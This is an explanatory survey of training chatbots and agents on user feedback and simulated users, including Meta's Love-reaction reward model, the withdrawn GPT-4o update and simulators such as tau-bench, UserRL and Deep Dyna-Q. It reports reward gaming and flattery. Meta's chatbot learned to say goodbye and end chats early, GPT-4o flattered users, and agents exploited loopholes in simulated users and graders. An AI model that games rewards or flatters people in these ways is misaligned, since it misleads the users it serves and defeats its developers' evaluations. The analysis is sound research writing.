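Longer tasks worry Cursor because they slow down feedback. Most interactions are still short, and users usually respond within an hour of Composer suggesting an edit. Jackson and colleagues expect future agents to work in the background and return to the user only every few hours or less often. This would give the model fewer judgments to learn from, although each would be clearer because the user would be assessing finished work. It is also hard to tell which of several hundred tool calls made the result good or bad. For Composer 2.5, Cursor inserted a short hint where the model had gone wrong, such as a list of the available tools, and trained the model to behave the same way without the hint. This helps with local mistakes, but a user who returns after several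 hours still gives only one judgment of the whole task.

### Meta's Love reactions

Feedback is far scarcer in ordinary conversation. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Meta's chatbot on "Love" reactions, heart emojis that users can attach to a message. Only about 0.1% of messages receive one. They chose this reaction over the thumbs-up because it correlated more strongly with whether new users were still active in their second week.

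They first trained a reward model, P[Love], instead of updating the chatbot directly from each reaction. The model estimates the probability that a response will receive a Love reaction, given up to ten turns of the conversation. Its training set had a million responses, of which 100,000 had Love reactions. At the natural rate, it takes about 100 million messages to collect that many, or about 27 years for a service that sends 10,000 messages a day.

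To check P[Love], Han and colleagues used it to score ten earlier versions of the chatbot on the same 10,000 prompts. The versions' average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in Love reactions in live A/B tests. This makes the reward model useful for deciding which version to release. But none of the ten had been optimised for Love reactions, so the result is weaker evidence about a chatbot that has been.

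The researchers then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter model with separate rewards for helpfulness, safety and P[Love]. They kept the weights on helpfulness and safety at 0.7 and 0.3 and varied only the weight on P[Love]. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

| Weight on P[Love] | Love reactions | Helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
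| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% gain is about 280 additional reactions per million messages. The 9.7% gain is much less certain, even with a million prompts on each side, because its 95% confidence interval runs from under 1% to almost 19%. Safety scores fell by similar amounts in both trained versions, probably in part because users seldom love a refusal, even an appropriate one, so P[Love] tends to score refusals low. Filtering the training data to address this barely helped.

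The model learned to say goodbye because people often use the heart to close a conversation. In the training data, a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as an average message to receive one. The most heavily trained version began to end conversations that users had not finished, and when one user typed gibberish, it said goodbye again and again. Both trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

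Love reactions increased, as P[Love] had predicted, but they were no longer a reliable sign of a good conversation. The reward model scores one response at a time, without the user's next message, so the chatbot lost no reward by ending a conversation too early. Han and colleagues chose the smaller weight as the better balance, and they suggest rewarding Love only when a response also scores high on helpfulness.

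### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

On Thursday, April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive decisions. The release was complete the next day. By Sunday, the company could see that something was wrong and changed the model's system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

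OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery, and that the ratings probably added to the flattery because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. This early assessment does not separate the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes. OpenAI's shorter account from a few days earlier, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

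Before OpenAI released the update, its automated evaluations looked good, but none of those it used to approve releases measured flattery. In an A/B test, the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users had responded well. It has since said that this was the wrong decision, and that it will block future releases over such concerns even when A/B tests look good.

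An A/B test is a weak check on this kind of training because it measures much the same thing as the reward. If users give a thumbs-up to flattery during training, they will do so in the test too. Cursor can at least check whether an edit is still in the code later. But someone who asks for advice about quitting a job may not learn for months whether the advice was good, and a flattering agent may meanwhile change what that person wants to hear.

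### Learning from one person's replies

*OpenClaw-RL* updates a personal assistant from its user's replies and is meant to allow live training without heavy traffic. It updates the model after every 16 samples. Wang and colleagues report that the assistant adapted to its users in about ten sessions.

The users were simulated and had very simple preferences. A language model played a student who disliked signs of AI writing such as bold text and numbered lists, a teaching assistant who wanted feedback of at least 100 tokens, and a teacher who wanted warm phrases such as "well done!". The assistant counted as adapted once its first response satisfied the user in three sessions in a row. The figure of ten sessions comes from training one model on all three users together. Adaptation took 15 sessions with a separate model for each user, the same as with two systems that keep notes about the user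 and leave the model unchanged. Real people rarely have preferences that are so easy to check, and they will not state them so consistently.

This is an early sign that a few sessions may be enough to adjust an assistant's style, but it isn't evidence that they could teach it to handle a difficult booking. Companies appear to have published little about live training with real users since March 2026, so Cursor's and Meta's accounts remain the main evidence.

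### What users have agreed to

Live training makes customers participants in an experiment, usually under terms of service they accepted when they signed up. Han and colleagues analysed Meta's conversations under such terms, after removing identifying details and getting approval from an internal review board. Unlike paid study participants, customers may not know that they are taking part. OpenAI's plan for an opt-in test phase before some releases is a small step towards making users aware.

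Business users also worry about the confidentiality of their code and documents. Removing names does not solve this, because source code can be sensitive even if it mentions no one. The Information's *Cursor Staff Investigated Whether Confidential Data Reached SpaceX for AI Training* covers the period when SpaceX was acquiring Cursor.

Public collections of conversations offer users a clearer exchange. WildChat gave people free access to ChatGPT models in return for their conversation records, and researchers can now use more than a million of these conversations without recruiting anyone.

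### Feedback in old conversations

Users in these records seldom rated an answer, but they often reacted to it in their next message. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) used a language model to classify the user messages in WildChat. About 27% of the messages retried a request and added feedback, such as a correction or a clarification, while only 1.25% were praise. Of the messages after the fifth turn, 83% retried a request with feedback.

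Jin and colleagues, most of them at Meta, train on recorded conversations with a method called Reinforcement Learning from Human Interaction (RLHI), which has two variants. In the first, a model rewrites the answer that the user complained about and is then trained to prefer the rewrite to the original. The second is for requests without feedback. The model writes 64 answers, and a reward model ranks them using a summary of that user's preferences, drawn from earlier conversations.

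Ten study participants preferred the trained models to the starting model 73% and 74% of the time. On an automated test of how well the answers suited particular users, the first variant gained 23.4 points with a filter that discarded bad data and only 2.5 without one. Training on data from 1,268 people also gave better results than training on the same amount of data from ten.

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, are more doubtful. They found that requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average, often because users were praising the model for going along with something it should have refused. Feedback is also hard to detect automatically. In 108 conversations they had labelled in full, GPT-4o-mini with their improved prompt found only 36% of the feedback, and 39% of what it flagged was not feedback.

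They then compared several ways of training on it. The table gives results for Vicuna-7B, a small open model, after training on WildChat. MT-Bench has 80 short two-part questions, and WildBench has longer, harder requests from real users.

| Training data | MT-Bench | WildBench |
|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 6.09 | 26.0 |
| Original answers, encouraged if praised and discouraged if criticised | 6.15 | 24.3 |
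| New answers to random requests | 6.19 | 28.7 |
| New answers where the user had complained, written without the complaint | 6.38 | 28.0 |
| New answers where the user had complained, written with the complaint | 6.86 | 23.4 |

GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model, wrote all the new answers. Showing it the complaints gave the best result on the short questions and the worst on the realistic requests in WildBench. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests are already specific, so a model that has learned to guess at unstated wishes may follow them less closely.

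Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, reply that the problem is largely in the evaluation. They asked models to revise faulty answers with and without the user's feedback. On real conversations, feedback raised the share of problems solved from 70% to 89% for a large model and from 26% to 53% for a small one. A language model then compared the two revisions. When only the revision with feedback had solved the problem, this judge preferred it just 34% of the time for the large model's revisions and 54% for the small model's.

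Their case is strongest on answers in which they had planted the errors themselves, because they knew what a correct revision looked like. Feedback also helped on these answers, raising the large model's success from 86% to 96%. On the real conversations, "solved" means that another model rated the revision as addressing the feedback, which favours revisions written with the feedback in view. That model's ratings also agreed only weakly with human ones. Biased judges may explain some of Liu and colleagues' disappointing comparisons, but they do not easily explain why the same training helped on one benchmark and hurt on the other, since GPT-4 graded both. The safest conclusion is that a complaint is good evidence of what was wrong with one answer for one user, but not necessarily a reason to change the answers everyone else gets. Don-Yehiya and colleagues' own filter accepted fewer than half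 of the complaints as reasons for such a change.

### The reply that the record does not contain

Each record of a conversation contains one reply from the assistant and the user's response to it. If a new policy would have replied differently, the record cannot show what the user would have done next, and better labels cannot fix this.

A recorded conversation doesn't show how the user would have responded to a different reply. Suppose an airline's old assistant told a customer, "Basic economy tickets can't be changed," and the customer wrote back angrily. A new assistant would immediately offer to cancel the ticket and book another. The customer might have agreed, asked about the refund or been just as angry. Even if a judge can tell that the new reply is better, the rest of the conversation is missing. Longer conversations are more likely to diverge from the record. If the new assistant's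 reply has an 80% chance of being close enough to the recorded one at each turn, only about a third of conversations will still match after five turns (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

For short decisions, statistics can recover part of what is missing. If the old policy chose at random among several actions and the developer recorded the probabilities, each recorded outcome can count more or less according to the *importance weight*

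$$w = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)}$$

If the old policy showed a suggestion 20% of the time and the new one would show it 40% of the time, each recorded response to it counts twice. Commercial systems routinely weight records this way, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* explains, and they cap the weights so that a few records don't dominate. When YouTube loosened its cap, one of its live measures worsened by 0.5%.

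The correction fails for actions that the old policy never took. It also becomes useless for long replies, because a reply's weight is the product of its tokens' weights. A 200-token reply has a weight of about 17,000 if each token is 5% more probable under the new policy, and almost zero if each is 5% less probable. With weights this uneven, a handful of conversations would determine nearly the whole update.

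For public records, developers usually cannot calculate the weights at all. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, trained on 14,000 WildChat conversations in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the replies, and nobody had published the probabilities. Their method asks how likely the model would have been to write each token of the recorded reply if it had already seen the user's next message:

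$$A_i = \log \pi_\theta(k_i \mid h, m, k_{<i}) - \log \pi_\theta(k_i \mid h, k_{<i})$$

Here $h$ is the conversation so far, $m$ is the user's next message, $k_i$ is a token of the recorded reply, and $k_{<i}$ are the tokens before it. If a user asked for a yes or no, got a full sentence and complained, the superfluous words become less likely given the complaint, and training discourages them. Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that using another model's replies biases the result, but the method still worked fairly well. On one test of general helpfulness, an eight-billion-parameter model improved from 49.3% to 51.9% and a smaller model improved by 8 points, though the smaller model lost about one point on difficult questions.

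The method can do this much because it doesn't need the missing response. It uses a complaint to repair the reply that caused it, which is the use for which recorded conversations are best suited. It cannot show whether asking a question first would have led to a better conversation. The same problem is more visible in RLHI. To avoid training on ChatGPT's output, Jin and colleagues kept the users' messages from WildChat and had a Llama model write new assistant replies around them. A user's complaint may therefore follow a reply that the user never saw and that doesn't have the fault the user complained about.

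When a user stops replying, the reason is also unclear. Of the roughly 20,000 conversations that Kleine Buening and colleagues started with, about 6,000 ended after the first answer. Some of those users had what they needed and others had given up, but their records look the same.

Live training lets a developer try a new reply on thousands of similar people and observe the average result. That is enough for training, although live training, like recorded conversations, doesn't show how one person would respond to two different replies. A developer without that much traffic has to use a user model to simulate responses to the new reply, and some researchers train user models on the users' messages in these same WildChat conversations.

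## Building a simulated user by prompting a language model

The quickest way to get a user model is to give a general language model a page of instructions for playing the customer. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (Gul, Laban and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the most common way to simulate users. It replaced an older method in which programmers wrote rules for the user's behaviour.

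### Users made of rules

In 2007, Schatzmann, Thomson and colleagues at Cambridge needed recorded dialogues to train a dialogue system, but they couldn't record any without a working system. To avoid this problem, they built a simulated user with a goal and an agenda, described in *Agenda-Based User Simulation for Bootstrapping a POMDP Dialogue System*. The *goal* contains constraints (a bar in the centre that serves beer) and requests (its name, address and phone number). The *agenda* is a stack of things the user still has to say, with the most urgent on top and "goodbye" at the bottom.

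At each turn, the simulated user takes one or more items off the top of a stack. If the user wants beer but the system offers a wine bar and asks about price in the same sentence, one rule adds the price to the stack and another puts a correction above it. The user therefore insists on beer first and mentions a cheap price a turn later.

This simulated user exchanged coded acts with the system instead of sentences, and the researchers set its probabilities by hand. It was still good enough to train the system, which after 60,000 simulated dialogues recommended a correct venue in 145 of 160 dialogues with 40 real people.

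In *A User Simulator for Task-Completion Dialogues*, Li, Lipton and colleagues (2016) built a similar customer for cinema bookings and added a component that turned the coded acts into sentences. They took the customers' goals from 280 real dialogues, which they had labelled with 11 kinds of act and 29 kinds of detail, such as the film and the starting time. Their customer never changes its goal partway through a dialogue. The main drawback of the method was that rules had to be written again for each new subject, which *MUSE* (2026) gives as a reason it was hard to extend. Li and colleagues also warned that an agent can easily learn the loopholes in simulators that learn from data, and so make failed dialogues look like successes.

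### What goes into the instruction

A language model already knows how people ask for things, so the developer has to write only what is particular to this customer. An instruction for the booking assistant might look like this:

| Part | Instruction to the model |
|---|---|
| Hidden goal | Your booking code is QX7T2M, a basic economy ticket from Boston to Denver on Friday evening. You want to fly on Saturday morning instead. If the airline cannot change the ticket, you will cancel and rebook, but only if this costs at most $150 extra. Otherwise you keep the Friday flight. |
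| Persona | You fly about once a year, don't know airline terms, and are typing on your phone at work. |
| Rules for revealing information | Start by asking to move your flight. Give the booking code and the $150 limit only if the agent asks about them. If the agent asks for anything not written here, you don't know it. |
| Stopping rule | When the agent has confirmed a new booking, or you have decided to keep the old one, write only DONE. |

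At each turn, a program sends the model this instruction and the conversation so far, then passes the model's reply to the agent. The agent never sees the instruction. When the reply is DONE, the program ends the conversation and scores it.

The goal includes conditions so that the outcome can be scored. Without the $150 limit, the simulated customer might accept a $200 rebooking in one rollout and refuse it in the next, so no single final booking would be correct.

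The persona changes how hard the task is for the agent. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), an extension of τ-bench, tested agents that help customers fix their phones. Some simulated customers played a patient 41-year-old office administrator, and others a 64-year-old retired librarian who gets flustered by technical terms. Agents generally did better with the administrator. With no persona, they did about as badly as with the librarian or worse, so omitting the persona also affects the difficulty.

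### τ-bench keeps the customer and the scorer apart

τ-bench has 115 shop tasks and 50 airline tasks. Each task has an instruction for the simulated customer and a list of the database changes that a perfect agent would make. The agent can see neither. GPT-4 plays the customer, and ordinary code calculates the reward:

$$r = r_{\text{action}} \times r_{\text{output}}$$

Each factor is either 0 or 1. The program checks the messages by searching for text. In the task with the water bottle and the pet bed, it looks for "54.04" and "41.64", the savings from the customer's two options.

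Flattering the simulated customer therefore doesn't raise the agent's score. The customer can still affect the score by asking for the wrong thing, so Yao and colleagues tested each customer's instruction with an agent and rewrote it until they found no more ambiguities. They ran every shop task more than 40 times and checked the ones where the agent rarely succeeded. Even so, of the 40 failures they examined by an agent based on GPT-4o, four came from mistakes in the customer's instruction.

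The model playing the customer also makes mistakes. Barres and colleagues had people review conversations from both domains and found errors by the simulated customer in 47% of the airline conversations and 40% of the shop ones. The error made the task impossible in 13% and 12% of conversations, respectively. According to *J-tau* (2026), τ-bench still contains some unsolvable tasks despite later revisions. These problems matter more in training than in testing. An unsolvable task only wastes computing time, because every rollout in its GRPO group scores zero. A customer mistake in one rollout out of eight is worse, because the agent learns to avoid whatever it happened to do in that rollout.

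In their phone-support tasks, Barres and colleagues reduced the simulated customer's error rate to 16% by giving it a simulated phone. When the agent asks whether airplane mode is on, the language model playing the customer calls a function that reads the phone's state and reports the result. The model mostly just puts into words the facts that the software provides.

τ-bench also repeats each task with the same simulated customer to see how reliable an agent is. Its *pass^k* measure is the chance that an agent succeeds at the same task $k$ times out of $k$. GPT-4o completed about 61% of the shop tasks on a single attempt, but its chance of completing a task eight times in a row was below 25%.

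### UserRL: training with eight kinds of user

*UserRL* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents a complete training system built around prompted users, with eight environments called gyms. The agent can talk to the user, search for information or submit an answer, although some gyms allow only one or two of these.

| Gym | The agent's task | What earns reward |
|---|---|---|
| Travel | Find out a traveller's preferences and recommend bookings | 0.2 for drawing out a preference or a useful search, 0.8 for an acceptable option, 1 for the best one |
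| Turtle | Work out the hidden twist in a strange story | Any improvement on the agent's best explanation so far |
| Function | Discover the rule that turns four numbers into one | 1 for the correct result on a test case |
| Tau | Complete τ-bench's shop and airline tasks | τ-bench's own score |
| Persuade | Argue a user out of a strongly held opinion | The number of steps the user moves on a seven-level scale, divided by 6 |
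| Intention | Find out what a vague request leaves unsaid | 0.4 to 1 per missing detail, less for asking about several at once |
| Telepathy | Guess what the user is thinking of | 1 for the correct guess |
| Search | Answer factual questions using the web | 1 for the correct answer |

The agents trained in the first five gyms and encountered the last three only in tests. A language model plays the user in most of the gyms, but in the Function gym a program can calculate every reply.

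Some gyms use separate model calls to simulate the user and score the agent, while others combine the two. In the Intention gym, the model writes the user's reply in one call, without access to the list of missing details, and uses that list to score the agent's question in another. In the Persuade gym, the model writes the reply and gives the user's new opinion in a single call, and that opinion determines the reward. An agent can therefore earn reward with anything that gets the model to report a changed opinion, even if it wouldn't persuade a person.

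Most turns in these conversations earn nothing, and training on each turn's own reward collapsed. In the Telepathy gym, for example, a question that rules out half the possibilities earns 0, although the final guess depends on it. Qian and colleagues therefore made two separate choices. The *turn-level reward* determines how much credit each turn gets, and the *trajectory-level score* is a single number for the whole rollout, which GRPO needs in order to compare the eight rollouts in a group. If $r_t$ is the reward at turn $t$, the two scores they tried were

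$$R_{\text{sum}} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t \qquad\qquad R_{\text{discounted}} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^{\,t-1} r_t$$

With their $\gamma$ of 0.8, a correct answer worth 1 counts as 0.8 at the second turn and 0.21 at the eighth. The plain sum counts it as 1 in both cases, so it gives the agent no reason to answer sooner.

When every turn in a rollout got equal credit, an agent with eight billion parameters did clearly better with the discounted score than with the sum, averaging 0.565 compared with 0.508. More elaborate ways of dividing credit among the turns did slightly worse, at 0.554 and 0.534.

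Before reinforcement learning, the agents learned to imitate about 1,000 good conversations in which GPT-4o had played both sides. Agents that skipped this supervised training stopped improving early, while those that had it kept improving and, in some gyms, finished with more than twice the score.

The best four-billion-parameter agent averaged 0.53, compared with 0.29 for the same model before any training and 0.44 for GPT-4o. Nearly all of this gain came from the gyms it had trained in. In the Telepathy gym, which was not used in its training, it went from 20 to 25 correct guesses out of 41, and in the Search gym from 107 to 108 correct answers out of 125.

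One training run has about 240,000 conversations, which would cost $600,000 with people at the earlier price of $2.50 a session. Even a commercial language model was too expensive for the roughly four million requests, so Qian and colleagues mostly trained against Qwen3-32B, an open model they could run themselves, and used GPT-4o as the user in tests. The agents still did well when the simulated user changed from Qwen3-32B to GPT-4o. Agents trained against GPT-4o did somewhat better, but they had an advantage because GPT-4o also played the user in the tests. Suh and colleagues later made a fairer comparison of simulators, with a final test on people.

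Qian and colleagues also tested two of their trained agents with real people in the Turtle and Telepathy gyms. Five unpaid volunteers, all doctoral students in computer science, played the user. Each agent guessed correctly in 32 of 41 Telepathy games with the students, compared with 25 and 23 when GPT-4o played the user. The smaller agent's Turtle score was 0.30 with the students and 0.18 with GPT-4o.

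This is surprising, since agents usually do worse with people than with prompted users, as Phan and colleagues found on τ-bench. Much of the explanation is in the conversation logs. GPT-4o's instructions allowed it to answer questions only with "Yes", "No" or "Maybe". The students knew not to give the answer away, but they treated the game as a joint effort and made it easier by dropping hints, such as that an event was in the past "but not that far". It is encouraging that the agents could use a kind of help they had rarely, if ever, received in training. But results with five helpful computer scientists are a poor guide to how the agents would do with impatient customers. And because no untrained model played with the students, the test doesn't show how much of the agents' success came from training.

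### Five ways a prompted user misleads an agent

Lin and Tomlin describe five flaws that make prompted users poor training partners. Each flaw leaves the agent without a skill it will need with people.

**The simulated user is already an expert.** A language model that plays a beginner in linear algebra still knows linear algebra. In Lin and Tomlin's examples, the simulated student immediately understands any explanation, corrects the tutor's mistakes and then proves a graduate-level theorem. A tutor trained with such a student never learns to explain well, because every explanation works.

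The obvious fix is to tell the model what it doesn't know. *The Imperfect Learner* (2025) tested this by telling models that they didn't know certain concepts and then asking about them, sometimes with trick questions. One small model, Qwen3-8B, still gave correct answers or explanations in 51% of its replies, and another, Gemma-2-9B, did so in 23%. Models often make this mistake even when they understand their role. In experiments for *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (2026), most of the open models could correctly identify what their character had seen or heard, but in most replies they still used information that the character couldn't have.

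*HACHIMI-II* (2026) proposes having the model predict what a particular student will do next, instead of acting as a weak student itself. The model can then use its knowledge of the right answer to work out where that student will go wrong.

**The simulated user has a perfect memory.** A language model can take in a 10,000-line code change at once, so a coding agent that trains with one has no reason to split its work into pieces a person could check, or to keep its reports short.

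A prompted user can still lose track of what it has already tried, even with the whole conversation available to it. *Reliable User Simulation in Complex Multi-Step Workflows* (2026) describes a simulated user that completed 92.8% of its workflows correctly when the assistant repeated the details of each attempt, but only 62.8% when the assistant reported just success or failure. In one case, the user was supposed to try five car models for a taxi booking, but it lost track and gave up after three. Prompted users can thus be much better than people at reading and worse at keeping track of what they have done, and neither difference helps an agent learn what real users find difficult.

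**The simulated user is too eager to help.** Real patients leave things out because they are embarrassed or don't realise that a symptom matters. A simulated patient has every symptom in its instructions and tends to recite them all, so a medical agent doesn't learn to ask good questions. Some developers even request this eagerness. The guidelines for simulated phone customers in *InfoPO* (2026) include "Be helpful and cooperative".

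The usual fix is a rule such as "do not reveal X unless asked", like the one about the $150 limit. Lin and Tomlin object that nobody can write such rules for everything, and that they are hardly better than telling the agent to ask more questions. The second objection seems too harsh. A rule for the simulated user changes which conversations earn reward, so the agent can learn through training which questions are worth asking. But the simulated user will still reveal the information whenever it is asked directly, so an agent could get it by working through a checklist of questions, which would annoy a real customer. Models also tend to exaggerate when following written instructions, and Phan and colleagues note that the exaggeration varies from one model to another.

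Giving the simulated user a past may work better than telling it what not to do. The simulator in *PersonaForge* (2026) has a connected set of background memories that the agent can't see. Without these memories, the simulator revealed more of its information at the start, and downstream task completion fell by 3.5%.

**The simulated user has no stable beliefs.** People usually change their minds for reasons that others can follow. Language models can contradict themselves within a single answer, as many did when they defended the claim that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. If a simulated user's agreement depends more on a message's wording than on its content, the agent doesn't learn how to inform people or win their support. The reward in UserRL's Persuade gym depends entirely on a simulated user's questionable changes of mind.

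**The simulated user has no real preferences.** Lin and Tomlin had a language model play a shopper looking for a first espresso machine that would last and be easy to clean. It readily accepted a machine that the shopping agent described as a great entry-level choice. A real buyer would think about scrubbing the machine every week and compare it with a few others. An agent trained with users who take the first decent offer doesn't need to learn to find out what they care about.

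Adding "be persistent" to the instruction makes the simulated user stubborn without giving it a reason to be. Suppose the simulated buyer now rejects the first two machines whatever they are. The agent can learn to suggest two machines it doesn't mean to sell and then the one it does, without asking any questions. Giving the buyer reasons would help more, such as a small kitchen, hard water and a previous machine that broke after a year. Lin and Tomlin suggest richer descriptions of this kind, or training the user model to pursue the goal itself.

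### When part of a person is enough

Lin and Tomlin answer their own criticism by saying that a partial model of the user may still be enough. They point out that most current test environments model just one feature of real users, which is that people don't say everything they want at the start.

*Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents* (2025) adds four kinds of uncooperative behavior. Its simulated customers ask for services the agent can't provide, go off topic, lose patience, or send incomplete messages. For example, one asks for a window seat on a train when the booking system has no seat selection. None of these customers is convincing as a person, but each gives the agent practice handling a situation that real users will present.

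The source of the reward largely determines how much a partial model can leave out. The booking assistant's reward comes from a program that checks the final database, so the simulated customer has to reveal the right facts at the right time and accept or refuse offers consistently, but it doesn't matter much if its messages are too polite. A tutor's reward depends on whether the student has learned something, so the simulated student has to be confused and gradually become less so. Prompted models are particularly bad at this, and a developer can't list every misunderstanding a student might have, so that information has to come from real students.

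## Learning a user model alongside the agent from a few real dialogues

A developer can use each conversation with a real person twice. The agent learns from it directly, and a user model learns from it too. The user model then supplies extra practice conversations until the next real one. Peng, Li and colleagues (2018) tried this with a cinema-booking assistant in *Deep Dyna-Q*. Their system is outdated because it picked each reply from a short list of standard moves, while today's agents write their own sentences. It is still the clearest example of this approach, because it is small enough to follow step by step and they trained some versions of it with people.

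### Dyna: practising in a learned maze

The idea comes from Dyna, which Richard Sutton proposed in 1990. *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming* describes a program that learns its way through a maze while building a world model. After each real step, the program records where the step led, then takes several hypothetical steps in the model. Sutton called these hypothetical steps *planning*.

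In the version called Dyna-Q, the program keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the future reward that follows from taking action $a$ in state $s$. A step brings a reward $r$ and a new state $s'$, and the program corrects its estimate:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\big[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\big]$$

The term in brackets is the difference between the step's value as judged after its outcome and the program's earlier estimate. $\alpha$ sets how far one step moves the estimate, and $\gamma$, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The same rule applies to real and hypothetical steps.

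The textbook chapter *Planning and Learning with Tabular Methods* gives results for a program learning a route through a maze of 47 squares. Without planning, the program needed about 25 trips to learn a near-optimal route. With five hypothetical steps per real step it needed about five trips, and with fifty, three. When the program first reaches the goal, it learns only that the last step was good, and without planning each later trip adds roughly one more step to the known route. With planning, the program can work backwards from the goal through the steps it remembers, even while it is still near the start.

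A world model that lacks a new shortcut is a bigger problem than one that contains a path that no longer exists. The program discovers the outdated path when it tries it, but it may never look for the shortcut. In the chapter's test, two of three programs never found the shortcut, and the more they planned, the less likely they were to discover it. The third found it because it received a bonus for trying actions it had not tried in a long time.

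A user model can go wrong in the same way. Suppose it predicts, incorrectly, that customers hang up when the agent asks about their budget. The agent stops asking, so no new conversation contains the question, and the error stays in the model.

### One round of Deep Dyna-Q

Peng and colleagues used a customer who wants cinema tickets as the environment, instead of the maze. The state summarises the dialogue so far, and each action is a *dialogue act*, such as asking for the date or stating a start time. Separate components translate between acts and sentences.

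The starting material was 280 labelled dialogues from Mechanical Turk, about 11 turns long on average. Peng and colleagues used them to give both the policy and the world model some initial training. They also built a simple rule-based agent and put 100 of its dialogues into the new agent's memory. Training then went in rounds, or *epochs*, each with four steps:

1. The agent holds one real dialogue. It earns 80 points for a correct booking and −40 for a failure, and loses a point at every turn.
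2. The agent updates its policy on a random sample from its memory of real dialogues.
3. The world model learns from the same memory.
4. The agent holds $K$ imagined dialogues with the world model and updates its policy after each one.

A small neural network with 80 hidden units estimates $Q$, since there are too many states for a table. Its loss is the average squared size of the correction in Sutton's rule:

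$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q'(s',a') - Q(s,a)\big)^2\Big]$$

$Q'$ is an older copy of the network, which the program replaces once per epoch so that the target does not shift with every update.

The world model is another small network. It receives the state $s$ and the agent's last act $a$, and combines them in a hidden layer $h$. From $h$ it predicts the probability of each possible user act, the reward, and the probability that the dialogue ends:

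$$h = \tanh(W_h(s,a) + b_h)$$

$$\hat{u} = \mathrm{softmax}(W_u h + b_u) \qquad \hat{r} = W_r h + b_r \qquad \hat{t} = \mathrm{sigmoid}(W_t h + b_t)$$

Each $W$ and $b$ stands for numbers that training adjusts. Two of the predictions are classifications and one is a number, so with the usual loss for each, the total for one turn is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{world}} = -\log \hat{u}(u) + (r - \hat{r})^2 - \big[t \log \hat{t} + (1-t)\log(1-\hat{t})\big]$$

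where $u$ is what the user really did, $r$ is the real reward, and $t$ is 1 if the dialogue ended and 0 if not. Suppose the agent asks which cinema the customer would like, and the model gives a 60% chance that the customer names one and a 30% chance that the customer asks which ones are available. If the customer names one, the first term is 0.5. If the customer asks what is available, it is 1.2, and training shifts probability towards that reply.

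During training, this world model replaces the customer as the source of both the replies and the reward, so mistakes in either directly affect what the policy learns.

### How many real dialogues the world model saved

In the main experiment, the "real" user was also a program, a rule-based cinema customer built by Li, Lipton and colleagues. The world model had to learn to imitate it. Using a program as the user let Peng and colleagues test each agent on 2,000 dialogues in each of five runs.

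| Version of the agent | Epoch 100 | Epoch 200 | Epoch 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No imagined dialogues | 43% | 53% | 65% |
| Ten imagined dialogues per real one ($K=10$) | 66% | 77% | 78% |
| $K=10$ with a frozen world model | 59% | 62% | 64% |
| Ten times as many real dialogues | 79% | 83% | 84% |

At epoch 100, ten times as much real experience raised the success rate by 37 points, while adding ten imagined dialogues per real one raised it by 24. The imagined dialogues gave about 64% of the benefit of real ones.

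The agent without planning took about 180 real dialogues to reach a success rate of 50%, and the agent with $K=10$ took about 50. The world model therefore saved about 130 dialogues, or 72%, worth about $325 at the earlier price of $2.50 a session. If we include the 100 dialogues that every agent had in its memory from the start, the totals are 280 and 150, and the saving falls to 46%. Both agents also depended on the 280 labelled dialogues, so "a few real dialogues" slightly understates the data they needed.

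Peng and colleagues then trained five versions with volunteers from Microsoft Research in 1,500 sessions. Each volunteer received a goal, could give up at any time, and said at the end whether the booking had succeeded.

| Trained with people | Epoch 100 | Epoch 150 | Epoch 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No imagined dialogues | 0% | 41% | 45% |
| $K=5$ | 46% | 56% | 60% |
| $K=10$ | 56% | 64% | 73% |

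At epoch 100, the agent without planning was still asking for details in a fixed order. When a volunteer asked which cinemas were available, it asked which cinema the volunteer would like. Its dialogues averaged 39 turns, with a limit of 40. The agent with $K=10$ did better at epoch 100 than this one did at epoch 200, so here too the world model at least halved the number of real dialogues needed.

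These results are encouraging but less precise than the simulated ones. Each version was trained only twice. The paper reports 150 dialogues per run but gives results up to epoch 200, so it is unclear how many dialogues the last column represents. The volunteers also judged success themselves, which the callers in the Cambridge telephone experiments did badly.

### When imagined dialogues start to do harm

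The results for the frozen world model in the first table show why step 3 is necessary. By epoch 300, the agent that practised with this model was no better than an agent trained without imagined dialogues. A likely explanation is that, as the agent improved, it kept reaching situations missing from the original 280 dialogues, and the frozen model could not learn what users did in them.

Updating the model doesn't remove the problem entirely. Peng and colleagues found that large amounts of poor practice help early in training, when almost any practice is useful, and can hurt a competent agent. They therefore reduced $K$ by hand late in training, for example after 150 epochs. Su, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminative Deep Dyna-Q*, tested what happens without that adjustment. (In their notation, $K=10$ means nine imagined dialogues for each real one.)

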